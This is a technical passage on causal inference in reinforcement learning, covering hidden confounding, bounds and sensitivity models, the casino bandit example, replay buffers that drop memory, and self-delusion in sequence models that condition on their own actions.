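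Propensities are often unavailable. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) describe advertising systems at Meta in which several ranking models, an auction and business rules together determine which advert appears, and no single step has a well-defined probability for the result. They instead trained a classifier to predict which policy a pairing of user and advert came from, and calculated the weights from its predictions. These weights can reflect only the classifier's input features, so they resemble average propensities. The method also assumes that a user's response to an advert does not depend on which policy showed it.

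Malmir and colleagues tested this on live traffic with the existing policy and five candidates to replace it. Weighting estimated the policies' click rates with an average error of 4.14%, but it picked the best candidate in 24% of 50 random subsamples, compared with 20% expected from guessing. A method that used the weights first when training a model to predict clicks and then when correcting the model's errors had an average error of about 2% and picked the best candidate 44% of the time. The candidates were nearly tied, and Malmir and colleagues conclude that a live test should decide between them.

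## Can data reveal a hidden common cause?

So far, the learner has needed to know one of three things about how the recorded actions came about: their direct causes, a set of variables that blocks the back-door paths, or the full propensities. Without this knowledge, a learner generally cannot detect a hidden common cause from the records alone, because worlds with and without one can produce exactly the same records.

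### Two explanations of the same records

Suppose an analyst knows only who smoked and who got cancer. In the smoking example, the expected numbers among 1,000 people are:

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoked | 79.8 | 202.2 |
| Abstained | 60.2 | 657.8 |

In the original model, a lesion causes the correlation and smoking is harmless, so the chance of cancer is 0.14 whether everyone smokes or everyone abstains.

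A model without a lesion can produce the same four numbers. In this model, each person smokes with probability 0.282, for reasons unrelated to health, and smoking causes cancer, which develops in 28.3% of smokers and 8.4% of abstainers. The chance of cancer is now 0.283 under do(smoke) and 0.084 under do(abstain). With smoking worth +1 and cancer −10, a causal agent should smoke in the original model and abstain in this one. More records could not distinguish the two models, because they would only give more precise estimates of the four numbers.

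Bareinboim and colleagues construct a similar pair for the clinic whose records lack the patients' ages. In the second clinic, physicians give drug A to a random fifth of the patients, A never works, and B cures 37.5% of patients. The records look the same as the first clinic's, but B is now the better drug. They therefore call the assumption of no hidden confounding "not testable in practice". The same goes for sequential ignorability, which makes this assumption at every step.

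Recording more variables divides the table into smaller tables, one for each combination of recorded values. Each smaller table can still be explained with or without a hidden common cause.

### Evidence against the assumption

The records alone cannot confirm that there is no confounder, but extra information can provide evidence of one. The most direct evidence comes from a small group whose actions were assigned at random. If a lottery made 100 people smoke, the model without a lesion predicts about 28 cancers, give or take 4 or 5, and the lesion model predicts 14. A result near 14 would count heavily against the first model. With only 20 people, the predictions would be 6 and 3, too close to tell apart.

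Bareinboim and colleagues note that a learner who goes online can make this comparison itself by checking whether the rewards from its own actions match the recorded ones. Before that, it cannot detect the bias.

A mismatch does not prove there is a confounder, because the people in the lottery might differ from those in the records, or being made to smoke might harm people in ways that choosing to smoke does not. A match does not rule out a confounder either, since the group may be too small to reveal a modest bias, or two hidden causes may cancel out on average.

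A negative control is an outcome that the action cannot affect but that a hidden cause might. Suppose half of all people with the lesion had a certain rash in childhood, and nobody else did. Then 26% of smokers and 4% of abstainers had the rash. Smoking cannot have caused a rash that appeared years earlier, so the two groups must have differed before anyone smoked. The analyst has to use medical knowledge to decide whether this difference also affects cancer. Even if the rash were equally common in both groups, there could still be a hidden cause unrelated to rashes.

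An instrument is a variable that influences the action, affects the outcome only through the action, and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. Suppose a lottery gives free cigarettes to a second group of 1,000 people, so that everyone with the craving and 90% of the others smoke. Of the 926 smokers, about 135 get cancer. If the other 74 people had smoked too, at most 135 + 74 = 209 of the group would have got cancer. But if nothing confounded smoking and cancer in the original records, the number would be 283. So either there is a confounder, or the lottery is not a valid instrument.

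The data can also show that the instrument is invalid. Suppose 60% of the lottery winners smoked and got cancer, while 60% of the losers smoked and stayed healthy. The chance of cancer under do(smoke) would then have to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.4, which is impossible, so the lottery must be related to cancer other than through smoking. Pearl's instrumental inequality generalises this check, but an invalid instrument can still pass it.

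### Bounds without assumptions

The reasoning about the 74 abstainers also works without an instrument. Smokers show what happens to them when they smoke, whatever made them do it. The only unknown is what would happen to the abstainers if they smoked. At best, none of them would get cancer, and at worst, all of them would. Therefore:

0.0798 ≤ P(cancer | do(smoke)) ≤ 0.0798 + 0.718 = 0.798

Similarly, the chance of cancer under do(abstain) lies between 0.060 and 0.342. For any outcome between 0 and 1, the general formula is

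P(a) × E[Y | a] ≤ E[Y | do(a)] ≤ P(a) × E[Y | a] + 1 − P(a)

Charles Manski and James Robins published bounds of this kind around 1990. The gap between the limits equals the share of people who did not take the action, so the bounds are narrower for common actions. Bareinboim and colleagues cite proofs that nobody can tighten these bounds without more data or assumptions.

Bounds of this kind can never show which of two actions is better, because the records always fit a world in which neither action affects anyone and a hidden cause produces the whole correlation. The lesion model describes such a world.

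Bounds on an action's risk can still be useful for comparing it with an option whose risk is known. If a trial showed that a third option led to cancer in 5% of people, that option would be safer than both smoking and abstaining, because their risks are at least 8% and 6% regardless of any hidden common cause.

### Limiting the influence of a hidden variable

The worst case in these bounds assumes that every abstainer would have got cancer if they had smoked, although 72% of smokers did not get cancer. Sensitivity analysis replaces this with a milder assumption about how strongly a hidden variable can influence the action.

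In 2006, the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed limiting the effect of the hidden variable on the odds of the action. The odds are the probability that somebody takes the action divided by the probability that they don't. His marginal sensitivity model assumes that for some number Λ of at least 1, and for every value u of the hidden variable,

1/Λ ≤ odds(a | x, u) / odds(a | x) ≤ Λ

Λ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding. In the smoking example, the overall odds of smoking are 0.282/0.718 = 0.39. People with the lesion smoke with probability 0.73, so their odds are 2.7, which is 6.9 times the overall odds.

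Under this assumption, an outcome can be at most Λ times, and at least 1/Λ times, as common among abstainers made to smoke as among actual smokers. With Λ = 2, the abstainers' chance of cancer would be between 0.141 and 0.566, because the smokers' chance is 0.283. Adding the smokers' own cancers gives

0.0798 + 0.718 × 0.141 = 0.181 and 0.0798 + 0.718 × 0.566 = 0.486

With Λ = 4, the upper limit comes from the people who stay healthy instead. They make up 0.717 of the smokers, so they would have to make up at least a quarter of that share, 0.179, of the abstainers if the abstainers were made to smoke. At most 0.821 of the abstainers could then get cancer.

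| Limit Λ | Chance of cancer under do(smoke) | Chance of cancer under do(abstain) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 0.283 | 0.084 |
| 2 | 0.181 to 0.486 | 0.072 to 0.107 |
| 4 | 0.131 to 0.669 | 0.066 to 0.155 |
| None | 0.080 to 0.798 | 0.060 to 0.342 |

The two ranges first touch at Λ = 3.4, where both include the true value of 0.14. A hidden cause can therefore explain the correlation without smoking having any effect only if it shifts some people's odds of smoking by a factor of at least 3.4, which the lesion easily does.

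The records do not determine Λ. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) leaves policymakers to choose it based on their prior beliefs about the hidden influence. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends trusting an estimate if the resulting range is narrow and collecting more data if it is wide, but a range may be narrow only because the chosen Λ is small.

A randomised trial can partly answer this question. If a trial found a risk of 0.14 under do(smoke), Λ would have to be at least 3.4. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues, 2023) uses randomised trials to test whether hidden confounding exceeds a given strength, and derives a lower bound on that strength from the test. Such a bound can rule out small values of Λ but cannot show that any value is large enough.

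*Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness* (2025) tries to fix two weaknesses in Tan's model. First, the model applies a single limit, Λ, to everybody, so a few people under strong hidden influence force the analyst to choose a large Λ for all. Second, the model requires that everyone had some chance of either action. In the clinic, age alone determined the drug, so no finite Λ is large enough.

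Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou used limits of this kind in 2018 to choose policies. Their method looks for the candidate policy that improves most on a baseline, such as current practice, in the worst case the limit allows. If no candidate is certain to improve on the baseline, the method keeps the baseline.

In the smoking example, current practice is worth 0.282 − 10 × 0.14 = −1.12 per person. With Λ = 2, the method's lower bound on the value of universal abstinence is −1.07, so it would recommend abstinence. With Λ = 4, the lower bound is −1.55, so it would keep current practice. The true value of abstinence is −1.40, so the recommendation based on Λ = 2 would make people worse off. The method's guarantee holds only if the limit Λ is large enough.

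### One confounded decision or many

A small hidden influence on each action in a sequence can add up to a large bias. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) uses a limit Γ on this influence. If two people have the same recorded history but different hidden variables, one person's odds of an action can be at most Γ times the other's.

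In one example, a hidden fair coin toss fixes each person's outcome at 1 for heads and 0 for tails, whatever actions they take. The average outcome across everyone is therefore 0.5 under any plan. At each step, a person with heads is a little more likely to choose action 1 than action 0, and a person with tails is equally biased toward action 0. As a result, people who chose action 1 every time mostly have heads, with odds of Γ^(T/2) after T steps.

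When the influence is very weak (Γ = 1.2), the average recorded outcome of people who always chose action 1 is 0.52 after one step, 0.71 after ten and 0.86 after twenty. With Γ = 2, it is 0.97 after ten steps. Weighting by propensities estimated from the records would give the same wrong numbers. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that when hidden variables can affect every decision, estimates from records are almost always open to doubt.

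The problem is easier if only one decision is confounded. Namkoong and colleagues give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Unrecorded illnesses may influence whether a doctor gives antibiotics on arrival, but later decisions follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. The analyst can then apply the limit to the first decision and treat the others as unconfounded.

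A simulation compared a policy that gave patients antibiotics immediately with one that did not, and the first was truly better. Each run ended when the patient died or left hospital, or after five steps. The simulated doctors' first decisions were confounded with Γ = 5. The bounds still showed that immediate antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A simpler method, which multiplies or divides every weighted outcome by Γ, could show this only up to 1.75.

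The bounds can also expose a false result. In a simulation of speech therapy for autistic children, the usual estimate favoured the worse of two treatment plans, but the bounds with Γ = 2 showed that confounding alone could explain that plan's apparent advantage.

In both examples, Namkoong and colleagues consider it plausible that hidden variables affect only one decision. Their method does not extend to several confounded decisions. Even without confounding, estimates became unreliable beyond about ten steps because too few patients in the data had followed the policies being evaluated.

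### Combining confounded records with online learning

A learner that can also experiment may use bounds to decide what to try. Bareinboim and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with the clinic. They start from a standard algorithm, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), which scores each drug by its average result so far plus a margin that shrinks as the learner tries the drug more often. UCB then picks the drug with the highest score, so it favors drugs that have worked well or whose effects are still uncertain.

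The experiment gave the learner 5,000 records from the confounded clinic and compared three ways of handling them. The first ignores the records. The second treats them as if they were the learner's own experiments. The third uses them only to calculate the assumption-free bounds and keeps each drug's score within its bounds.

| | Drug B cures 30% | Drug B cures 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Share cured by drug A | 0.4 | 0.4 |
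| Recorded cure rate of A | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded cure rate of B | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Bounds for A | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 |
| Bounds for B | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

When B cures 30% of patients, treating the records as experiments is worse than ignoring them. The learner starts out preferring B, and 10,000 of its own experiments do not fully correct this. The bounds make almost no difference here because they allow B a cure rate as high as 50%, which is higher than A's.

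When B cures 10%, the bounds let the learner settle on A almost immediately. B can cure at most 30% of patients, so the learner stops trying it as soon as its experiments show that A does better. The learner with the bounds did no worse in either case than the one that started from nothing, and Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the guaranteed limit on its losses is never worse than that of plain UCB.

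Stronger assumptions allow faster learning. *Provably Efficient Causal Reinforcement Learning with Confounded Observational Data* (Wang, Yang and Wang, 2020) assumes that the records contain enough variables to correct the bias completely. These variables may block the back-door paths, or they may capture an intermediate step that carries the action's whole effect, which lets the learner work out that effect despite the hidden cause. The records then count as additional experience, and the guaranteed limit on the learner's loss shrinks towards zero as the records become more informative. If the records give only bounds, the advantage over a learner without records disappears in the long run.

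For sequences, researchers build the bounds into the Bellman equation. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses this lower limit on the value of the best policy:

Q(s, a) = P(a | s) × [R(s, a) + γ × expected value of the next state] + (1 − P(a | s)) × [worst reward + γ × worst next value]

Here R and the next state's probabilities come from the records. The equation weights them by the probability that the behaviour policy took the action, and gives the remaining weight to the worst case. Replacing the worst case with the best case gives an upper limit.

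The limits can be wide. In Zhang and Bareinboim's example, the physician gave the drug to half of the patients at each corticosteroid level. The limits on the chance of good health per visit are then 0.125 and 0.625 at a low level, and 0.075 and 0.575 at a high one. Over an unlimited number of visits, the best rule's value has a lower limit between 7.5 and 12.5 and an upper limit between 57.5 and 62.5. The true value is about 54, while the estimate taken directly from the records was about 24. Using the limits therefore avoids a serious error but leaves a lot of uncertainty.

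Even so, a learner may benefit from optimising the lower limit. In *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, programs were trained to play the video game Pong from recordings of an expert player, but the left and upper parts of their screen were masked, hiding the opponent and the score. The expert hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better than they were. Standard deep Q-networks (neural networks trained to estimate Q-values) did not learn to play well from these recordings, and neither did one that practised directly on the masked game. A version trained on the lower limit did better than the standard networks in all twelve confounded Atari games tested, including Pong.

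Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, use the upper limit to guide a learner that then practises for itself. At each step, the learner receives a bonus of γ × U(s′) − U(s), where U is the upper limit on the value of a state. This rewards it for moving towards states that might be valuable. A poor limit can slow learning, but bonuses of this form do not change which policy is best.

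One test environment is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The demonstrator that produced the records saw all 11 measurements of the robot's state, but the learner could not see the angle of the thigh joint. Without the records, the learner reached less than half the performance of a learner with all 11 measurements, and existing ways of using the records did not solve the problem. Across several simulated robot tasks, the learner with the new bonus consistently outperformed one without a bonus and two whose bonuses ignored confounding.

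The proof that U is an upper limit does not fully apply to these experiments. To handle continuous movements, Juliani and colleagues replaced the best possible action with an average over the demonstrator's actions, on the assumption that the demonstrator is competent. They also considered only nearby states instead of the best state anywhere. The learned U may therefore be lower than the true value of some states, although the bonus still leaves the best policy unchanged.

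## Does learning from one's own actions guarantee the condition?

Most of the misleading records so far came from other people's choices, made for reasons the learner could not see. A learner's records of its own actions can also mislead it. The learner should know why it acted, but what it knows when it calculates values is not always what it knew when it acted.

### The argument that online learning is already causal

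Schulte and Poupart argue that when an agent learns from its own experience, the averages it calculates are already interventional values. They describe the agent as "transparent to itself", meaning it is aware of the causes of its actions. If so, no hidden variable can influence both its actions and its rewards.

The argument is that in online learning, the policy that gathers the data uses the same observations as the policy the agent is trying to improve, so the agent observes every cause of its recorded actions. A learner that observes every direct cause of an action gets the same value from seeing the action as from setting it.

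The argument still holds when the agent explores. An agent might pick a random action one time in ten and otherwise take the action that currently looks best. This policy differs from the one the agent is learning, but it adds only a random number that affects nothing except the action. Many learning programs also store past experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. The buffer mixes the behaviour of many earlier versions of the policy, but the argument still applies if all the versions used the same observations.

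In the 2025 version of their work, Schulte and Poupart replace this self-awareness with a test of whether the learner could carry out the policy that produced the data. This is easier to check because it only requires comparing the information the policy used with the information the learner has. A learner could still fail this test on its own data.

### A casino that exploits inclinations

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, describe agents who do not know the causes of their own actions. (A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options, where the learner sees only the reward of the option it picks.)

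A casino has two slot machines. It has discovered that a gambler's choice between them depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the lights are blinking, although the gamblers don't realise this. Half of the gamblers are drunk, and the lights blink half of the time, independently. The machines can detect drunkenness, and the casino sets the chances of winning as follows, with an asterisk for the machine that gamblers choose when left alone:

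| | Sober, lights off | Sober, lights on | Drunk, lights off | Drunk, lights on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.10* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10* | 0.20* | 0.40 |

Gamblers who play as they please win 10% of the time when sober and 20% when drunk, so each machine pays out 15% of the time. The law requires at least 30%. To check this, inspectors choose gamblers and machines at random and pay the gamblers to play. Machine 1 then pays out (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20)/4 = 30% of the time, as does machine 2, so the casino passes.

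Suppose one gambler chooses machines by feel and carefully counts his own wins. He will estimate each machine's win rate at 15%, although he would win 30% of the time if he chose by flipping a coin. His observational value is half of the interventional one, even though he learned online from only his own actions.

Standard bandit algorithms avoid this error. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl tried four of them, including UCB, which did as well as the inspectors' random choices. An algorithm picks the machine regardless of what the gambler would have played, so its averages approach the correct interventional value, 0.30 for both machines. But because these values are equal, the algorithm finds the better machine for a particular gambler no more often than chance.

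A gambler can beat both figures by noticing which machine he is about to play and then playing the other one. This wins 50% of the time when he is sober and 40% when he is drunk, or 45% overall. Even a player who knew about the drink and the lights could not do better, because the gamblers are always inclined to play the worse machine.

### Choosing with the inclination in view

Write i for the agent's inclination, the action it would take if left alone, and Y(a) for the potential outcome under action a. Bandit algorithms normally look for the action with the highest E[Y | do(a)]. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose choosing the action with the highest

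E[Y(a) | i]

This is the average outcome of taking a among people inclined towards i. The rule is called the regret decision criterion because using it means checking whether the agent would have done better by going against its inclination. For a gambler inclined towards machine 1, the average outcome is 0.15 on machine 1 and 0.45 on machine 2.

The criterion sometimes advises people to follow their inclination. In the hockey model, half of the players want to shoot from close to the goal, and they score half of the time when they do. The other half would never score by shooting. The rehearsed move succeeds a third of the time. A coach who ignores the players' inclinations should always order the move, which gives a scoring rate of 1/3. A coach who lets the players who want to shoot do so and orders the move for the rest gets ½ × ½ + ½ × ⅓ = 5/12.

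To use the criterion, an agent needs a value for each pair of inclination and action. The records of gamblers playing freely supply the values for following an inclination. With only two machines, arithmetic can supply the rest. When inspectors make everyone play machine 2, half of the players were inclined towards it anyway, so

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × E[Y(2) | inclined towards machine 1]

and the unknown value is 0.45. The gamblers' records and the inspectors' trial each make the machines look identical, but together they reveal the best strategy, even though nobody has yet tried it.

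With three machines, the same equation has two unknowns, and the agent generally has to experiment. The experiment is like an ordinary randomised trial, except that the agent first notes its inclination and then lets chance decide whether to follow it, so each inclination has its own trial. In 2017, Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim combined these trials with ordinary trials and ordinary records, so that each source of data can improve the estimates from the others.

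### Tests of the criterion

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl tested the criterion in simulations based on Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that keeps a probability distribution for each machine's payout rate, draws one value from each and plays the machine with the higher draw. They compared it with two other versions. The first keeps separate distributions for each inclination. The second, a causal version, also uses the gamblers' records as its starting estimates of the payout from following an inclination, and is biased towards the action that the criterion favours.

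In the second casino in the tests, gamblers playing freely win 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2. In a randomised trial, however, machine 2 is slightly better, winning 37.5% of the time against 35% for machine 1. Gamblers inclined towards machine 1 would win 60% of the time on machine 2, and gamblers inclined towards machine 2 would win 30% of the time on machine 1. Going against one's inclination is again the best rule, and it wins 45% of the time.

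Each simulation lasted 1,000 plays, and the results below are averages over 1,000 repetitions. Regret is how many fewer wins a player had than one who could see the drink and the lights.

| | Regret in the first casino | Regret in the second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Thompson sampling | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| With the inclination | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| With the inclination and the records | 0.9 | 4.7 |

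The first row is close to what the payout tables imply. In the first casino, the standard algorithm wins 30% of the time instead of 45%, which means 150 fewer wins in 1,000 plays. In the second, always playing machine 2 would mean 75 fewer wins and choosing at random would mean 87.5 fewer, so 1,000 plays were too few for the algorithm to tell the machines apart reliably.

Most of the improvement comes from seeing the inclination. The records add a smaller gain, which luck could hide in any single run because the regret typically varied by 15 to 18 wins between runs. The simulations also gave the algorithms exact knowledge of each player's inclination and an accurate set of records, which a real casino would not provide.

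### Why the casino does not refute the argument

The inclination works because it carries the hidden influence. Drink and lights affect which machine a gambler wants to play, and an agent that notices the want before acting can let it, a rule and perhaps a coin settle the final choice. The inclination is then the only direct cause of the action apart from the coin, and the agent observes it. By the result about direct causes,

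E[Y | i, a] = E[Y | i, do(a)]

Both sides equal E[Y(a) | i]. In their 2026 introduction to the field, Bareinboim and colleagues use causal graphs to make the same point, showing that conditioning on the intended action blocks the back-door path from the final action to the reward. They also rename the rule the counterfactual decision criterion.

A gambler who always follows his inclination satisfies the equation but lacks positivity. He never plays machine 2 while wanting to play machine 1, so his own experience contains no data on the strategy that would serve him best. He has to go against his inclination at least sometimes to learn that strategy's value.

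The equation also fails if the hidden cause affects whether agents follow their inclination, even when they notice that inclination. Suppose drink has this effect, and only sober gamblers ever resist their inclination. Then gamblers who are inclined to play machine 1 but switch to machine 2 win 50% of the time, whereas the rate would be 45% if everyone with that inclination switched.

In discussing the gambler, Schulte and Poupart accept that people can be unaware of what causes their intentions. They consider this unlikely for a computer program, because its interface defines its possible inputs, and those inputs cause its outputs. A learner that has all of these inputs gets no new information from the program's inclination. Bareinboim and colleagues argue that the casino example is realistic for people, citing research on decisions made without awareness.

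The two positions are therefore compatible. Standard algorithms learn interventional values from their own choices, as Schulte and Poupart claim, and an agent that observes everything that influences its inclination loses nothing by ignoring the inclination. The casino example shows that an agent that observes less can learn the wrong values by following its inclinations. It also shows that even the right values may omit information the agent could have used.

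### When following the inclination matters

An agent that may use its inclination can always ignore it, so its best rule is never worse than the best rule without it. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this for bandits and for sequences of actions, and show that the inclination adds nothing unless a hidden variable influences both it and the reward. But an agent that uses its inclination has more payout rates to learn, four instead of two with two machines and 100 instead of 10 with ten machines. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which a larger set of possible actions can offer a higher reward but requires more exploration.

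An agent can also use another agent's inclination. Skalnes (2022), in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward*, imagines a car with a computer in its steering wheel that detects which way the driver turns the wheel and then decides which way the car goes. The driver reacts to road conditions that the computer cannot detect, so the driver's choice is evidence about those conditions. The computer can learn when to override the driver by counting crashes separately for each combination of the driver's choice and its own. This requires that the computer detects the driver's choice accurately and that the road does not change before it acts.

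In Zhang and Bareinboim's medical example, a physician always chooses the worse of her two options. An assistant who asks what she is about to do and then does the opposite would help each patient as much as someone who measured the patient's mood and finances and used them correctly, and the assistant would not need to record either.

To handle a sequence of actions, Bareinboim and colleagues add the intended action to the state. If the hidden variable takes a fresh value at each step, the pair of state and intention has the Markov property, and the usual Bellman equation applies to it. In their example, a shop manager decides whether to restock. At every step, the average reward is 0.9 if a program does the opposite of what the manager intends and 0.1 if it does the same. With a discount factor of 0.9, always doing the opposite is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, and always following the manager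 is worth 1. Always doing the opposite also beats the best rule that considers only the stock, so a program that replaces the manager entirely loses useful information, even though the manager's decisions are bad. Because consulting a person at every step may be burdensome, they also develop a method for programs that can do so only a limited number of times.

In a sequence of actions, changing one action can change the next inclination. Skalnes lets the computer control the car's turn signal as well as its wheel. If the computer reverses the signal, the driver may turn the wheel differently, so the computer never observes what the driver would have done had it left the signal alone. It can still learn the value of a rule that reacts to whatever the driver does next. But its intervention records do not directly show what reversing both choices would have achieved on the trips where the driver,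 left alone, would have chosen a particular signal and turn.

### Experience stored without the memory behind it

A program may have all the inputs to its decision when it acts but lose some before it learns. For agents that act on memory, Schulte and Poupart's theorem applies only if the learner conditions on the agent's beliefs about the hidden state, or on the history that produced them. A replay buffer that stores only the current observation, action, reward and next observation contains neither.

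Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a building every afternoon. A short corridor is blocked on half of all days, and whether it is blocked doesn't change during the day. The robot passes the corridor in the morning and sees whether it is blocked. In the afternoon, it chooses its route at a junction from which it cannot see the blockage. Taking the corridor is worth 1 if it is open and 0 if it is blocked, and the long way round is always worth 0.6. The robot's policy still includes a little exploration, so the robot takes the corridor on 90% of open days and 10% of blocked days.

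Over 1,000 days, the robot takes the corridor 500 times and succeeds on 450 of those trips. If the buffer contains only what the robot saw at the junction, the observational value of the corridor is 0.9. The interventional value is 0.5, because the corridor is open on half of all days. The morning's observation influenced the action and is linked to the outcome, so it is a confounder for the learner, even though the robot itself made the observation.

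A learner that relies on the 0.9 will send the robot through the corridor every day, for an average reward of 0.5. The old policy earned 0.75, so learning from its own experience has lowered the robot's reward. If the learner had stored the morning's observation, it would have found that the corridor is worth 1 on open days and 0 on blocked days, and the robot could have earned 0.8.

Unlike a learner with only fixed records, the robot will eventually correct the mistake. Its new policy ignores the morning's observation, so its new trips succeed at the true rate of 0.5. But if the robot pools them with the old trips, the average for the corridor will take another 1,500 days to fall to 0.6, the value of the long way round. A buffer that discards old data would correct the mistake sooner.

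Storing the probability with which the policy chose each action also removes the bias. The robot chose the corridor with probability 0.9 on each of the 450 successful trips, so the weighted estimate for the corridor is (450/0.9)/1,000 = 0.5. The learner would then prefer the long way round, which is the best choice for a robot that cannot remember the morning. The learner can also condition on the stored probability, which then plays the same role as the gambler's inclination. A probability of 0.9 means that the robot saw an open corridor, so the learner gets a value of 1 when the corridor is open and 0 when it is not.

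### Shorter histories and better-informed teachers

The same thing happens when a new policy uses a shorter history than the policy that gathered its data. To save computation, a developer might replace a network that reads the last 50 observations with one that reads the last 10, and train the new network on the old one's experience. If the old network acted on something it saw 30 steps earlier, that observation is a hidden cause of the action in the new network's data. Recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past in an internal state, create the same risk if the learner starts from a blank state in the middle of a stored sequence. A learner that keeps the whole sequence does not need the old internal state, because the network calculated that state from the sequence.

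As before, missing information causes a bias only if the old policy used it. If the robot had never used its morning observation, the average at the junction would have been the correct 0.5.

Developers sometimes withhold such information on purpose by training a policy to imitate a teacher that sees more. In a simulator, for instance, the teacher can read the state of the corridor directly, while the student has only the robot's camera. Schulte and Poupart call this asymmetric imitation. Their driving example with the invisible tail lights has the same structure, as do the masked Atari games in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

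Suppose the teacher takes the corridor as often as the robot did, and the student imitates the teacher as well as it can. The student sees only the junction, where the teacher takes the corridor on half of all days, so the student does too. Based on the records, the student should earn 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, the same as the teacher. But the student's choices don't depend on whether the corridor is open, so it earns only 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55.

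In the simulator, the learner can also fix this problem by using the teacher's inputs to calculate values, even if the student won't have them when it acts. At the junction, the corridor is open half the time, when it is worth 1, and blocked half the time, when it is worth 0. Averaging gives the correct value of 0.5, so the student learns to take the long way round, which is worth 0.6.

Even then, the teacher's records may lack the action that would help the student most. If the student could check the corridor each morning, and each check reduced its reward by 0.05, it would get 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. The teacher can already see the corridor's state, so checking would only reduce its reward, and a good teacher never checks. The student would have to try checking for itself to learn how much it helps.

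## What happens when a sequence model conditions on its own actions?

A sequence model is trained to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. Language models are the best-known kind, and their items are words or pieces of words. If the sequences record an expert's alternating actions and observations, the model learns to predict both what the expert will do next and what the expert will then see.

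Such a model can also be used to act. At each step, a program samples an action from the model's prediction of the expert's next action, so an action with a predicted probability of 0.3 is chosen 30% of the time. The program carries out the action, adds it and the resulting observation to the sequence, and runs the model again to get the next prediction. This resembles the student who imitates a better-informed teacher, except that every later prediction now depends on the student's own earlier actions, where the training data had the expert's.

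Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, show that the model's own choices then count as evidence about things it has never observed. They call the resulting errors self-delusions. (Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, use the word for something else, namely false answers that a language model gives with high confidence.)

### The prize and the frog

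One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

A model trained on these records assigns probability 1/2 to the expert opening box 1. After the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with probability 1. Both predictions are correct for anyone watching the expert, because the expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there.

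Suppose the model now chooses which box to open. Its predictions favor neither box, so it picks one at random, say box 1. The sequence then contains "opened box 1", just as it would if the expert had opened it, so the model predicts a prize with certainty. It would predict the same after opening box 2, but a box chosen at random contains the prize only half of the time.

The interventional prediction gets this right. Write θ for the hidden location of the prize. Setting the choice from outside does not move the prize, so both locations keep their probability of 1/2:

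P(prize | do(open 1)) = Σ_θ P(θ) × P(prize | θ, open 1) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

Conditioning replaces P(θ) with P(θ | open 1), which is 1 for box 1 and 0 for box 2. In 1,000 games of each kind, one would expect:

| | Box 1, prize | Box 1, frog | Box 2, prize | Box 2, frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert plays | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| The model plays | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

Training on more of the expert's games would not help, since they all end with a prize.

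### How an action becomes evidence

Ortega and colleagues trace the error to a single factor. After an action a and an observation o, there are two ways to update the probability of the hidden task θ. Using ∝ for "proportional to", they are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Conditioning on an action and intervening on it both take account of the observation, but only conditioning includes P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken this action if the task were θ. That factor is legitimate evidence about θ when the expert acted. When the model acted without knowing θ, its action provides no new evidence about θ, but conditioning still treats it as if the expert had chosen it. In a longer sequence, conditioning includes one such factor for every past action.

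The expert need not be perfect for this to matter. Ortega and colleagues also consider a bandit problem with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best machine plays it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model plays machine 3 first. The formulas then give these probabilities that machine 3 is the best:

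| | Conditioning on the play | Intervening on the play |
|---|---|---|
| Before playing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After a win | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| After a loss | 0.33 | 0.08 |

When the model conditions on its own actions, even a loss on machine 3 raises the probability that machine 3 is the best. A loss is three times as likely on a bad machine as on the best one, but the expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best than if it is not. Each losing play therefore doubles the odds of machine 3 being the best relative to any other machine. After ten losses in a row on machine 3, the model's probability that machine 3 is the best would be above 0.99.

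Ortega and colleagues simulated six runs of 20 plays, three in which the model conditioned on its past actions and three in which it treated them as interventions. When the model conditioned on its actions, it settled on a bad machine in two of the three runs. In one of these, it played the same machine 19 times and won only five plays. When the model treated its actions as interventions, it tried more machines at first and then chose the best one in at least four of the last five plays. Six runs only illustrate the effect, but their results are consistent with the calculation.

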